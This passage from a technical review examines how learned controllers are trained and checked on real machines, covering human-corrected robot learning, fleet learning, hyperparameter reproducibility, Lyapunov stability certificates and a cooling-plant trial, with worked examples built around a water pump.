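Jianlan Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, a system in which a person helps the robot while it learns. Training for a new task works as follows:

1. The person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns from them to recognise success in camera images, and its output serves as the reward.
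2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the person takes over with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong. A script or the person resets the scene between attempts.
4. The learning algorithm draws half of its data from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the practice runs. The person intervenes less as the policy improves.

The table shows six of the tasks. The comparison policies only imitated human actions. Most of them had as many episodes and corrections as HIL-SERL, but the policy for the whip learned from 50 demonstrations and the one for the pan from 200.

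| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

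Each success rate comes from 100 trials, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 3%.

Jianlan Luo and colleagues report one training time and one success rate per task, so their results don't show how much a second training run would differ. They count scripted motions, practice, planned stops and computation in the training time, but don't report how long the demonstrations or any earlier runs with other settings took.

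The robot depended heavily on human help. On the three tasks where the team provided neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time but inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard.

### How robots learn from fewer trials

A learned dynamics model lets a controller train on predicted steps. An hour at one decision per second yields 3,600 real steps, but a model built from them can generate millions of predicted ones. The model adds hyperparameters, such as its size and the length of each predicted run, and the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

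An algorithm can also store every step and, after each new one, perform several updates on old steps drawn at random. With 20 updates per step, the same hour gives 72,000 updates. Too much reuse can compound a value function's errors, as in fitted Q evaluation, so developers often train several value functions and use the average or the lowest of their estimates. The number of updates per step and the number of value functions are then hyperparameters too.

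Extra updates also take computing time. A simulator can be paused during an update, but a robot keeps moving. Mahmood and colleagues tested programs that alternated between updating and choosing actions, so they used fairly long intervals between actions to limit the number of steps that the updates disturbed.

Starting from a pretrained policy saves the trials that a robot would otherwise spend on random movements. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They adapted it with 400 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small network to correct it:

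action = base action + α × correction.

The correction starts at zero, and α limits its size. The robot uses the correction only if the value function predicts a gain of more than δ over the base action.

Suppose the pump's old controller sets the speed to 60%, and α limits corrections to 5 percentage points. The learned policy proposes 63%, with a predicted return of 80.3, compared with 80.0 at the old speed. If δ is 0.5, the pump stays at 60% because the predicted gain is only 0.3. This suits an owner who already has a working controller, but if the best speed is 75%, the learned policy can't reach it because α limits it to 65%. The owner would also have to choose both α and δ.

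Corrections also need a reasonable base policy. When Jianlan Luo and colleagues tried an older method of this type, it succeeded in 97% of pan flips but never inserted the memory card or assembled the dashboard. Plain imitation from 200 demonstrations had succeeded in only 12% of memory card insertions and 35% of dashboard assemblies.

*ReF-HIL* (Shaoyin Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning more from each human intervention. When a person takes over, the method lowers the estimated value of up to ten actions just before the takeover. It also learns a reference action for each state from successful human runs. The policy can maximise estimated value as long as its actions resemble human ones. If they stray too far, the method pushes them back towards the reference.

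The experiments covered five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and inserting a plug, with 20 demonstrations each. The robot first reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, or about 11,000 to 38,000 decisions. Final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. The learning curves are averaged over 20 episodes, so if the 90% figure comes from them, it means 18 successes out of 20. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would succeed at least 18 times in about one in five sets of 20 episodes, so the robot may have reached 90% early by luck.

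The method adds hyperparameters for how closely actions must resemble human ones. It also requires a person to watch the training, correct mistakes, and mark situations from which the robot can't recover. Jianlan Luo and colleagues warn that if the person repeatedly takes over for long stretches that end in success, the value function's estimates become too high and training can become unstable.

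An operator could help a pump controller in this way only if the effects of its mistakes appeared quickly. The operator could not tell, for example, which of last month's speed changes had clogged the membrane.

### Practising without constant supervision

Fang and colleagues wanted a robot to practise without a person resetting the scene and judging every attempt. They chose eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that one attempt could start where another ended. GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model that processes images and text, identified which tasks were possible in the current scene.

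The program then favoured tasks with low recent success. It weighted each task by one minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts. If two tasks were possible and had success rates of 90% and 40%, the robot would practise the second 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra also judged each attempt by comparing images taken before and after. Its judgements matched human labels on all 100 image pairs in a separate test.

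In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts. A person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest period without help was 48 minutes.

The average success rate over five training runs with different seeds rose from 55% to 71.9%, so the result is less likely to reflect one lucky run than most results on physical robots. But the evaluation took a lot of work, because people judged 160 attempts for each run at every checkpoint they tested, about a third as many as the robot made in its six hours of practice. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they chose α, δ or the other hyperparameters.

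HIL-SERL achieved much higher success rates, usually in less time. Its robots learned one task at a time and the tasks were different, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms. Still, human corrections probably account for much of the difference, given how badly HIL-SERL did without them on two of three tasks.

### Ninety-six robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) used many robots to make up for the lack of corrections. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, call this approach Collective Experience Learning. Up to 96 two-armed robots practised the same task and shared one policy. In the largest experiment, the robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes.

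The policy learns by imitating the robots' own successful attempts. After a failed attempt, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and finds the ten most similar passages in successful attempts. The policy then trains on those passages more often. People reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

The table gives phone-packing results from 120 trials per policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each robot practised for about seven hours regardless of fleet size, and the robot-hours are estimated from that figure.

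| Robots | Robot-hours | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 79.2% |
| 4 | 28 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 55 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 110 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 220 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 440 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 660 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, training made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not have collected enough varied successes to match the failures. The table has only one policy per fleet size, and 120 trials can't reliably distinguish 95.0% from 98.3%. But success rose with every increase in fleet size, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend. A single pump could collect 110 hours of experience in under five days, though all of it would come from one machine under one week's water conditions.

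People had already done much of the teaching before this stage, because the starting policy came from human demonstrations followed by practice with corrections. For phone packing, this practice produced 978 successful recordings of two to three minutes each. People controlled the robot in 58% of the frames, or roughly 20 to 30 hours in total. During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and people had to label every one.

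Yu and colleagues also trained a single robot with RL Token, another 2026 method, which learns small corrections to a frozen policy. After about 40 complete episodes, with a person in control for roughly 40% of the time, it succeeded in 85.0% of phone-packing trials, close to the result from 16 robots without human corrections. On stool assembly, however, it finished slightly below its starting policy (80.8% against 81.7%). The researchers also changed the limits on RL Token's corrections for some tasks, so its settings were not the same throughout.

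The most useful results for someone who has to choose hyperparameters come from six further experiments with 16 robots. In each, Yu and colleagues changed one part of the method:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Keep less of the earlier priorities (0.80 instead of 0.88) | 70.8% |
| Keep more of them (0.95) | 82.5% |
| Send the new policy to the robots every 100 updates instead of 500 | 75.0% |
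| Send it every 1,500 updates | 80.0% |
| Ignore failures when choosing what to practise | 64.2% |
| Use only the matching passages, without the second before and after | 57.5% |

The priorities determine how often the policy trains on each passage. Lowering the share kept from 0.88 to 0.80 turned an improvement over the starting policy into a loss of eight percentage points. Four of the six changes left the robots performing worse than before training. Each experiment takes about 110 robot-hours, so all six would take one robot nearly four weeks of continuous work.

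The original settings beat every alternative. If the researchers chose those settings based on these same tests, the size of the lead is partly luck. Each row also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Hyperparameters on different robots

Mahmood and colleagues published results for both good and bad hyperparameter settings. Their two main tasks were moving two joints of an industrial arm to bring its tip to a target, and turning a single motor to a target angle. They scored each of 30 settings by its average return over the whole training run. With every algorithm, some settings produced effective movement and others produced no learning. The choice of setting could matter much more than the choice of algorithm.

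Settings that did well on the arm also tended to do well on the motor. The correlation was positive for all four algorithms and clearly so for three. The researchers then used the best settings from the arm on four other tasks, including driving a small wheeled robot and docking it at a charger. Three of the algorithms learned on every task the researchers tried them on, but the fourth, DDPG, did poorly. These results, like the simulated JumpStart results, support starting with settings from a similar machine. However, simple hand-written controllers outperformed the learned ones overall, sometimes by a large margin.

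To see how much the random starting weights mattered, Mahmood and colleagues reran four settings of each algorithm with five different sets of weights. Changing the weights usually affected the score less than changing the setting did, but in four of the eight combinations of algorithm and task, the four settings ranked in a different order.

In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) repeated part of this study in Denmark. They took the five best settings for PPO and for TRPO, an older relative, and trained each with ten seeds on the same type of arm, which took 300 robot hours. The table compares the original single runs with the new averages.

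| Original rank | TRPO, original | TRPO, repeated | PPO, original | PPO, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 136 | 177 | 137 |
| 2 | 139 | 140 | 150 | 87 |
| 3 | 131 | 112 | 138 | 90 |
| 4 | 123 | 98 | 137 | 119 |
| 5 | 123 | 107 | 136 | 82 |

Nine of the ten scores fell. Including the one that rose, the average drop was 12% for TRPO and 30% for PPO. We should expect some decline, because the best five of 30 single runs will usually include some that scored well by luck, which doesn't carry over to new runs. Differences between the two laboratories may also have contributed. Lynnerup and colleagues conclude that one run doesn't represent a setting's usual performance.

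PPO's best setting stayed in first place, but its second-best fell to fourth. The setting that rose from fourth to second did so only because Lynnerup and colleagues excluded one failed run as an outlier. That run's returns stayed below −400 for an unknown reason, and including it would have put the setting last. A plant owner shouldn't exclude such a run unless she knows that the cause won't recur.

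Lynnerup and colleagues also trained TRPO ten times on the arm with the same seed. The first seven runs were similar, but the last three diverged. Ten runs in the manufacturer's simulator stayed close together, so the researchers suspect a physical cause, such as delayed sensor readings. Repeating a seed on a pump would not guarantee the same result either.

The pump's owner would do well to save part of her tuning budget for repeating the best two or three settings.

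### Before and after the published run

None of the newer projects reports how many settings failed before the final one worked. If HIL-SERL's developers had tried 30 settings on the memory card, at 1.5 hours each, the search would have taken 45 hours with a person present. They may have tried far fewer, but we can't tell from the published training time.

Some of the tuning may have taken place in simulators, even for robots that never trained in one. HIL-SERL builds on RLPD, an algorithm that was tested on simulated benchmarks. HIL-SERL's usual settings, like DreamerV3's fixed ones, may therefore be based partly on simulated trials that aren't counted as robot time.

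The tests after training were also short. With HIL-SERL, inserting a memory card takes 4.8 seconds, so 100 trials amount to eight minutes of operation. Jianlan Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard during insertion and forced grippers open during other tasks. They describe examples in which the policies recovered, but don't give a success rate for these disturbances. Yu and colleagues leave longer deployments to future work.

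## Proofs and statistical tests of stability

A stability proof can cover every state in a region and all later times, while trials cover only the starting states and durations tested. But a proof applies to equations that model the system, and the pump's owner has no accurate ones.

### A proof that holds in the model and fails on the plant

Let x be the error in the tank level, in centimetres, and u the pump's deviation from its usual speed. Suppose that

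x_next = 1.1x + bu,

so the error grows by 10% a step without control, and b measures how strongly the pump affects the level. The controller is u = −kx, where k is its gain. Together they give x_next = (1.1 − bk)x.

A Lyapunov function has to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If V(x) = x², each step multiplies V by (1.1 − bk)², so V falls whenever 1.1 − bk lies between −1 and 1, that is, when bk lies between 0.1 and 2.1.

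If the engineer's model has b = 0.5 and she chooses a gain of 4, then x_next = −0.9x. V falls by 19% a step, which completes the proof. On the real plant, b might be 0.7. The same controller then gives x_next = −1.7x, and a level error of 1 cm grows to 2 metres in ten steps. The proof is correct for the model, but the real pump has a stronger effect than the model assumes.

She can guard against this by proving stability for every plausible b. If b lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the gain has to be above 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 1/3 and below 2.1 ÷ 0.7 = 3. A gain of 2 at least halves the error at each step for any b in that range. But if her data narrowed b only to between 0.03 and 0.7, the gain would have to be above 3.3 and also below 3. She could not then prove any fixed gain stable, even though the plant may be easy to control.

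Real pumps also have speed limits, so the proof may not cover every state. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1, and b = 0.5. From an error of 6, the strongest possible correction gives 6.6 − 0.5 = 6.1, so the error grows. With a gain of 2, the region of attraction runs from −5 to 5. If the engineer knows only that b is between 0.3 and 0.7, she can prove stability only for errors from −3 to 3.

With more variables, engineers look for a *level set*, which contains all states where V is below some value. If V falls at every step from every state in the set, no path that starts there can leave, because leaving would require V to rise.

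### Training a controller and its certificate together

When the controller is a neural network, nobody can find a suitable V by inspection. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as V and call it a *certificate* if it meets the conditions of the proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained both networks together for systems with known equations.

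The method relies on Zubov's theorem, which describes a Lyapunov function that also marks the edge of the region of attraction. The function's value at a starting state comes from adding up the distance from the target along the whole future path, then squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the tank example, an error of 4 shrinks to zero and has a finite total, so its value is below 1, while an error of 5 stays at 5 forever, so its total is infinite and its value is 1.

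The training has four steps:

1. Choose some training states inside the current estimate of the region and others outside it. (On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain, so random sampling would mostly have missed it.)
2. Train the certificate towards Zubov's function and improve the controller alongside it. Enlarge the training domain when simulated paths that settle at the target pass outside it.
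3. Search for counterexamples, which are states where V fails to fall. The search starts from many states and moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse. Retrain on the states it finds, and repeat until several rounds find none.
4. Pass both networks to a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove the conditions for every state.

A search that finds no counterexample is not a proof, because it checks only finitely many states. A verifier covers infinitely many by computing bounds over whole boxes of states. In the tank model with b = 0.5 and a gain of 4, V changes by 0.81x² − x² in one step. For errors between 1 and 2, the first term is at most 3.24 and the second is at least 1, so the change is at most 2.24. This bound doesn't rule out a rise, so the verifier splits the box. Between 1 and 1.1, the change is at most 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so V falls. Ten boxes of this width cover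 the range, and the same calculation shows that V falls in all of them.

A box that includes the target cannot pass this test, because the smallest x² in it is zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore leave out a small level set around the target. They prove that every path from the larger region enters the small set and stays there, which is enough for most machines.

Dividing each variable's range into ten gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Good verifiers use tighter bounds and split boxes only where necessary, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of variables. The verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues extended took about four seconds for systems with two variables and 21 hours for the cart and pole, which has four. For a six-variable drone, it took 58 hours to prove only that paths can't leave a certain inner set.

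The table compares the resulting regions with those from the best of three earlier methods. Each volume's unit is the product of the units of all the variables, so volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | Variables | Volume of region | Best earlier volume | Strongest check passed for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Proof |
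| Vertical take-off aircraft, in a plane | 6 | 19,100 | 50 | Counterexample search |
| Drone, in a plane | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | Counterexample search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | – | Counterexample search |
| Drone, in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | – | Sampled paths |

The gains are large, but smaller in width than in volume. A region with 330 times the volume in four dimensions is about 4.3 times as wide in each direction, and one with 150,000 times the volume in six dimensions is about 7.3 times as wide. The method was also more reliable, succeeding with all five seeds on every system. The best earlier result for the cart and pole came from a method that succeeded with one seed in five.

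For the twelve-variable drone, the search often kept finding counterexamples even after long retraining, although more than a million sampled paths all settled at the target. These results are compatible because a state where V rises shows that V is a faulty certificate, not that the drone is unstable there.

Each record from the filtration pilot at Drayton Valley had 142 numbers after cleaning, far more than such a verifier can handle. The pilot's engineers would have to describe the plant with perhaps three or four variables, and everything they left out would become model error.

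Linear plants can be checked without boxes. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) treat each nonlinear unit of the network as a gain that may vary between fixed limits. The pump's speed limit is an example, since it keeps the effective gain between 0 and k. Suppose the tank's error follows x_next = 0.9x + 0.5u, so that it shrinks without control. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.9 minus half the effective gain. This factor lies between −1 and 1 for every effective gain from 0 up to 3.8, so one calculation covers all states. For networks with many units, the calculation becomes a set of matrix inequalities that standard software can solve. Training does not guarantee stability, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui accept a controller only if it passes a separate check afterwards. The method still requires the plant's equations.

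### Where model error enters the proof

The engineer can split the tank's next error into the model's prediction and a correction for the unknown part of b. With b = 0.5 ± 0.2, the prediction has size |1.1 − 0.5k| × |x|, and the correction is at most 0.2k × |x|. The error is sure to shrink if

|1.1 − 0.5k| + 0.2k < 1.

A gain of 2 passes, with 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, but a gain of 4 fails, with 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The second term grows with the gain, so a controller that acts more strongly needs a more accurate model of what its actions do. All proofs for unknown systems need some version of this second term and differ mainly in where that term comes from.

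Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, got it from a Gaussian process, the statistical model that SafeOpt also uses. Their method needs a rough physical model, a Lyapunov function, and a policy that is already stable in a small region. The Gaussian process estimates how the real system differs from the rough model, with an interval around each estimate. The method then repeats three steps:

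1. Improve the policy, and find the largest level set in which V falls even at the pessimistic end of the intervals. The program checks this on a grid of states, with an extra margin for the states in between.
2. Within that set, try the action whose outcome is most uncertain, provided that the next state is sure to stay in the set.
3. Update the Gaussian process with the result.

In the tank example, an estimate of 0.5 for b with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a two-standard-deviation interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The speed limit then allows a proof of stability from −3 to 3. If safe trials narrow b to between 0.45 and 0.55, the proven region grows to −4.5 to 4.5, and the range of permitted gains widens from between 0.33 and 3 to between 0.22 and 3.8.

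Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. Their rough model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the proven region was larger and the policy much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. But they replaced the proven interval width with two standard deviations, as users of SafeOpt do. The condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, while the theorem requires it to hold at all states at once. The grid also limits the method to systems with few variables.

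In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (August 2026), Hu, Liu and Wang separate learning the model from proving stability. They assume that the system's rates of change are weighted sums of known functions with unknown weights. For a pendulum, the functions are the angle, the speed, the sine of the angle and the motor's torque. They compute the weights from recorded data, train a controller and certificate on the resulting model, and check the certificate's conditions with the verifier dReal.

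The records must vary enough to separate the functions' effects, and a plant's log may not. Suppose the old controller always used a gain of 2, and the log shows x_next = 0.1x. That fits both a tank with x_next = 1.1x + 0.5u and one with x_next = 1.5x + 0.7u. A new gain of 4 would be stable on the first and unstable on the second. Ten more years of records at a gain of 2 wouldn't show which tank the plant has, but records made with small random changes to the pump speed could.

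Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing both states and actions at random. They needed only 300 records for a chaotic system with three variables, and 50 each for a magnetically levitated ball and a pendulum. An engineer can set a pump's speed at random, but not the state of a half-clogged membrane.

The pendulum experiment added errors of up to 0.01 to the recorded rates of change. The theorem requires V to fall for every model that could have produced the data. The worst case is 2pq, where p is V's sensitivity to model error and q is how strongly the data errors affect the model at a given state. To make the condition easier to check, the method replaces 2pq with αp² + q²/α, which is never smaller. For example, when p = 2 and q = 0.5, the product 2pq is 2, while the replacement is 4.25 for α = 1 and exactly 2 for α = 0.25. Training also sets α, which ended at 0.249 for the pendulum.

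More records didn't make this proof easier, because the method assumes a worst-case total error that grows with the number of records. Errors therefore don't average out as they would in ordinary statistics. Hu and colleagues still obtained certificates with up to 1,000 records.

The proof is weakest near the target, where dReal can't decide and the argument instead needs an upper limit on how sharply the system's equations curve. The estimate of this limit is the largest value found at many sampled points, but the true maximum could lie between them. For the levitated ball, the argument fails if the relevant curvature is more than 54% above the estimate. The chaotic system and the pendulum have wider margins, so an underestimate is less likely to matter there.

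### A finite-sample theorem whose conditions conflict

An engineer could run the controller many times and check whether V usually falls, instead of building a model. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem for this kind of test. The theorem concerns *mean-square stability*, meaning that the average squared distance from the target goes to zero.

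The test uses M runs of T steps each. Let c be the squared distance from the target, capped at a value C, and let L be a candidate Lyapunov function that lies between α₁c and α₂c. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Under the policy, the states settle into a single long-run distribution.
- The runs can start from any state near the target.
- The distribution of states approaches the long-run one fast enough. Its total distance from that distribution, added up over T steps, is at most 2T^γ for some γ between 0 and 1.

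The data then have to meet two conditions. Averaged over all steps and runs, the change in L plus α₃c must be at most −ε, so L has to fall by at least ε per step on average. The runs also have to be long enough, with

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1 − γ)), where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C.

If so, according to the theorem, the system is stable with probability at least

1 − exp(−2M × ((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²), where b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C.

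No data can meet both conditions. Within a run, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first. L stays between 0 and α₂C, so it can't fall by more than α₂C in total. But the second condition makes T at least b₁/ε, and a fall of ε per step over that many steps adds up to at least (α₂ + α₃)C, which is more than α₂C.

The published settings for the simulated test illustrate the conflict. They include ε = 0.0001, C = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005, and an L for which α₂ is at least 0.01. With these values, the theorem requires runs of more than 150,000 steps, while the training runs had 250. Over 150,000 steps, L would have to fall by 15, but with α₂ = 0.01 it can't start above 10. A larger α₂ raises the 15 and the 10 by the same amount.

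Fitting L to the tested runs would invalidate the probability even if the conditions were compatible. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to be from its true mean. The inequality applies when L is fixed before anyone sees the runs. Han and colleagues' training program keeps adjusting both L and the policy to the runs it collects, and stops once the test succeeds for some value of α₃. If a bad controller had a 5% chance of passing one test, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. Freezing the policy, L and α₃ before collecting fresh runs for the test would avoid this problem.

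The simulated test still provides some evidence for the training method. The controller had to balance a pole and bring its cart to the centre of the track, using a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. In the plotted runs, controllers trained with the new method did this from several starting positions, while those trained with REINFORCE, the older algorithm it extends, left the cart off-centre and the pole swinging. Han and colleagues don't report how often either method failed.

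### Reusing the runs that produced the certificate

Fresh runs are expensive on a real plant, so a bound that remains valid after fitting, without new runs, would be useful. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) derives one. Suppose an engineer records the peak pressure in 1,000 independent runs and uses the highest as her limit. Only one run determined that limit, so the other 999 serve as a test of it, even though she looked at them all. The chance that the next run exceeds the limit is one in 1,001, provided that conditions stay the same.

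Rickard and colleagues apply this idea to neural certificates. Their training program keeps track of a subset of runs from which it would have produced the same certificate. The smaller this *compression set*, the lower the bound on the chance that the certificate fails on a new run. The program can discard runs that violate the conditions, but it must add them to the compression set, which raises the bound.

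Their certificates cover a fixed number of steps. One kind proves that the system reaches a goal, another that it avoids an unsafe region, and a third that it does both. They tested all three on a simulated system with two variables, using 1,000 runs of 100 steps and a confidence level of 99.999%. The bounds on the failure rate averaged 2.6%, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively, and no certificate failed on additional runs.

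Simply counting how many runs fail, without a certificate, gave tighter bounds. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the failure rate is at most 1.1% at the same confidence. Counting took seconds, while training the certificates took between two and four and a half hours on average. In a harder example, where about 1.3% of runs entered the unsafe region, counting gave a bound of 3.8% and the certificate gave one of 38.7%. Counting is therefore the better choice for an owner who only wants to know how often a finished controller fails. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate mainly as a step towards designing controllers.

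Either way, the runs have to be independent, come from one fixed policy, and start under the same range of conditions as later operation. A thousand day-long runs of the pump would take 2.7 years, and neighbouring days aren't independent. Even with that many runs, a bound of 1.1% would allow four bad days a year. Much shorter runs are quicker to collect but don't capture slow clogging.

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) applies the same training procedure to systems that change continuously. Rickard and colleagues note that this requires limits on how fast the system can change, because something could go wrong between two readings.

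### A certificate fitted to one flight

Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, fitted Lyapunov functions to the recorded altitude of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that hit severe turbulence over Greenland in 2024. Each function V is a weighted combination of the squared altitude error, the squared rate of change of that error, and their product. A neural network sets the weights so that V falls at as many recorded moments as possible. Noise makes V rise at some moments, so Shen allows it to rise at a rate of up to ε, and after the fit chooses the smallest ε that covers the whole record.

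This condition is too weak to establish stability. Every finite record has some largest rate of increase, so a suitable ε exists for any V the program produces. The condition also allows V to rise at a constant rate forever, so the altitude error may grow forever too. The usual definition of stability under disturbances also requires V to fall when the error is large compared with the disturbance.

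Shen obtained ε = 4.89 for the climb and level flight, and 2.35 for the period up to the start of the incident. The lower figure doesn't mean the aircraft had become more stable, because the second V gives the squared altitude error about a tenth of its earlier weight, and multiplying any V by a constant changes ε by the same factor. During the incident, the network's weights diverged and the program found no certificate. Shen points out that this doesn't prove instability, since a poor choice of learning rate could have the same effect.

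Rickard and colleagues can give a failure rate for future runs because they have many independent runs from one distribution, which a single flight can't provide. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025), Shen's follow-up, proposes the same method for robots but reports no experiments.

### Disturbances, delays and further learning

A stability proof that assumes no disturbances can still be useful when they occur, but its conclusion changes. With a gain of 2 and b = 0.3, the tank's error halves at each step. If varying inflow adds up to 1 cm a step, the error eventually stays within 2 cm, because a 2 cm error halves to 1 cm and the inflow adds at most 1 cm back. The error needn't go to zero, so the tank would fail the definition of stability that Han and colleagues use, even though its error stays bounded. A single large disturbance can also push the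 system out of its region of attraction, and the proof doesn't apply outside that region.

Delays can overturn a proof completely. Suppose the level sensor's reading arrives one step late. The tank then follows

x_next = 1.1x − bk × x_previous,

which is stable only if bk lies between 0.1 and 1. A gain of 2 was safe for every b from 0.3 to 0.7 without the delay. With it, b = 0.7 gives oscillations that grow by about 18% a step. The gain now has to be between 0.33 and 1.43. An engineer can include a known delay in a proof by treating recent readings and actions as part of the state, but each one adds a variable for the verifier. None of the proofs above includes a delay as published. A count of failures on real runs does include whatever delays the plant had at the time.

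| Guarantee | Starting states | Errors and disturbances | Learning after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | A verified level set | None | Needs a new proof |
| Calafiore and El Ghaoui | All states, if the main inequalities hold | None | Needs a new proof |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A level set that grows with the data | Model error within the intervals | Allowed inside the set, with a check of each new policy |
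| Hu and colleagues | A verified level set | Bounded errors in the recorded data | Needs a new proof |
| Rickard and colleagues | The same distribution as in the tested runs | Random disturbances like those in the tested runs | Needs new runs |

A proof that takes hours to renew therefore can't cover a controller that updates its policy every second. The owner could let a copy learn in the background from the pump's data, check the copy once a month, and install it only if it passes. Between checks the pump would run a fixed policy, so it would adapt more slowly, but the proof or test would cover the policy in use. If she wants the installed policy to keep changing, she needs a check that runs as fast as the updates, such as a run-time safeguard.

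## Reports from operating plants

A few companies have let learned controllers run equipment that their businesses depend on. Their reports are the only evidence of how these controllers perform when sensors drift, seasons change and nervous operators are watching. The reports are hard to check because most come from the organisations that built the controllers.

### Two cooling plants without a simulator

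*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Jerry Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, the published case most like the pump. Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested it on two chiller plants, which cool the water for a building's air conditioning. One served a university campus, the other a complex of shops, flats, restaurants and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant.

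Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Existing controllers then tracked those settings. The reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because that choice affects the plant for two hours or more and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

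The team had less than a year of logs from the old controller, which followed fixed rules. Many of its settings never changed, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load and to ignore the actions. Their predictions had small errors but were useless for choosing between actions. The team eventually discarded the old log and trained only on data that BCOOLER collected, although the old log was about ten times larger. BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, and the team retrained it daily.

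It chose each action in four steps:

1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the actions.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that have limits of their own.
3. Discard any combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions breaks a limit.
4. Pick the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagree. When exploring, favour disagreement instead.

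Suppose the water must stay below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5°F, the combination passes, because the mean plus one standard deviation is 44.7°F. If the standard deviation is 1°F, the sum is 45.2°F and BCOOLER discards the combination.

The paper lists BCOOLER's hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.001 and 128 units per layer, but doesn't describe a search for them. The team used what it calls unit tests to decide whether a new model was good enough to install. Engineers worked out from experience and old data how the plant should respond to a change in one setting, such as raising a chiller's 42°F target by half a degree. They compared this with the model's prediction and averaged the errors over a few dozen such relationships. The team accepted some changes to the model that improved this score but made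 ordinary prediction error worse.

The pump's owner could use this method. She knows that a faster pump raises the membrane pressure, so she can reject a model that predicts no change, even if it fits her log well. These tests use knowledge that isn't in the log, but they can't catch a mistake in a relationship that nobody thought to test.

Each trial lasted three months and compared BCOOLER with the old controller, which engineers had tuned beforehand. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed complex.

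This is the best-designed comparison among the industrial reports here, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment runs near capacity and leaves the controller fewer choices. Both trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, so savings could be lower over a full year with a hot summer.

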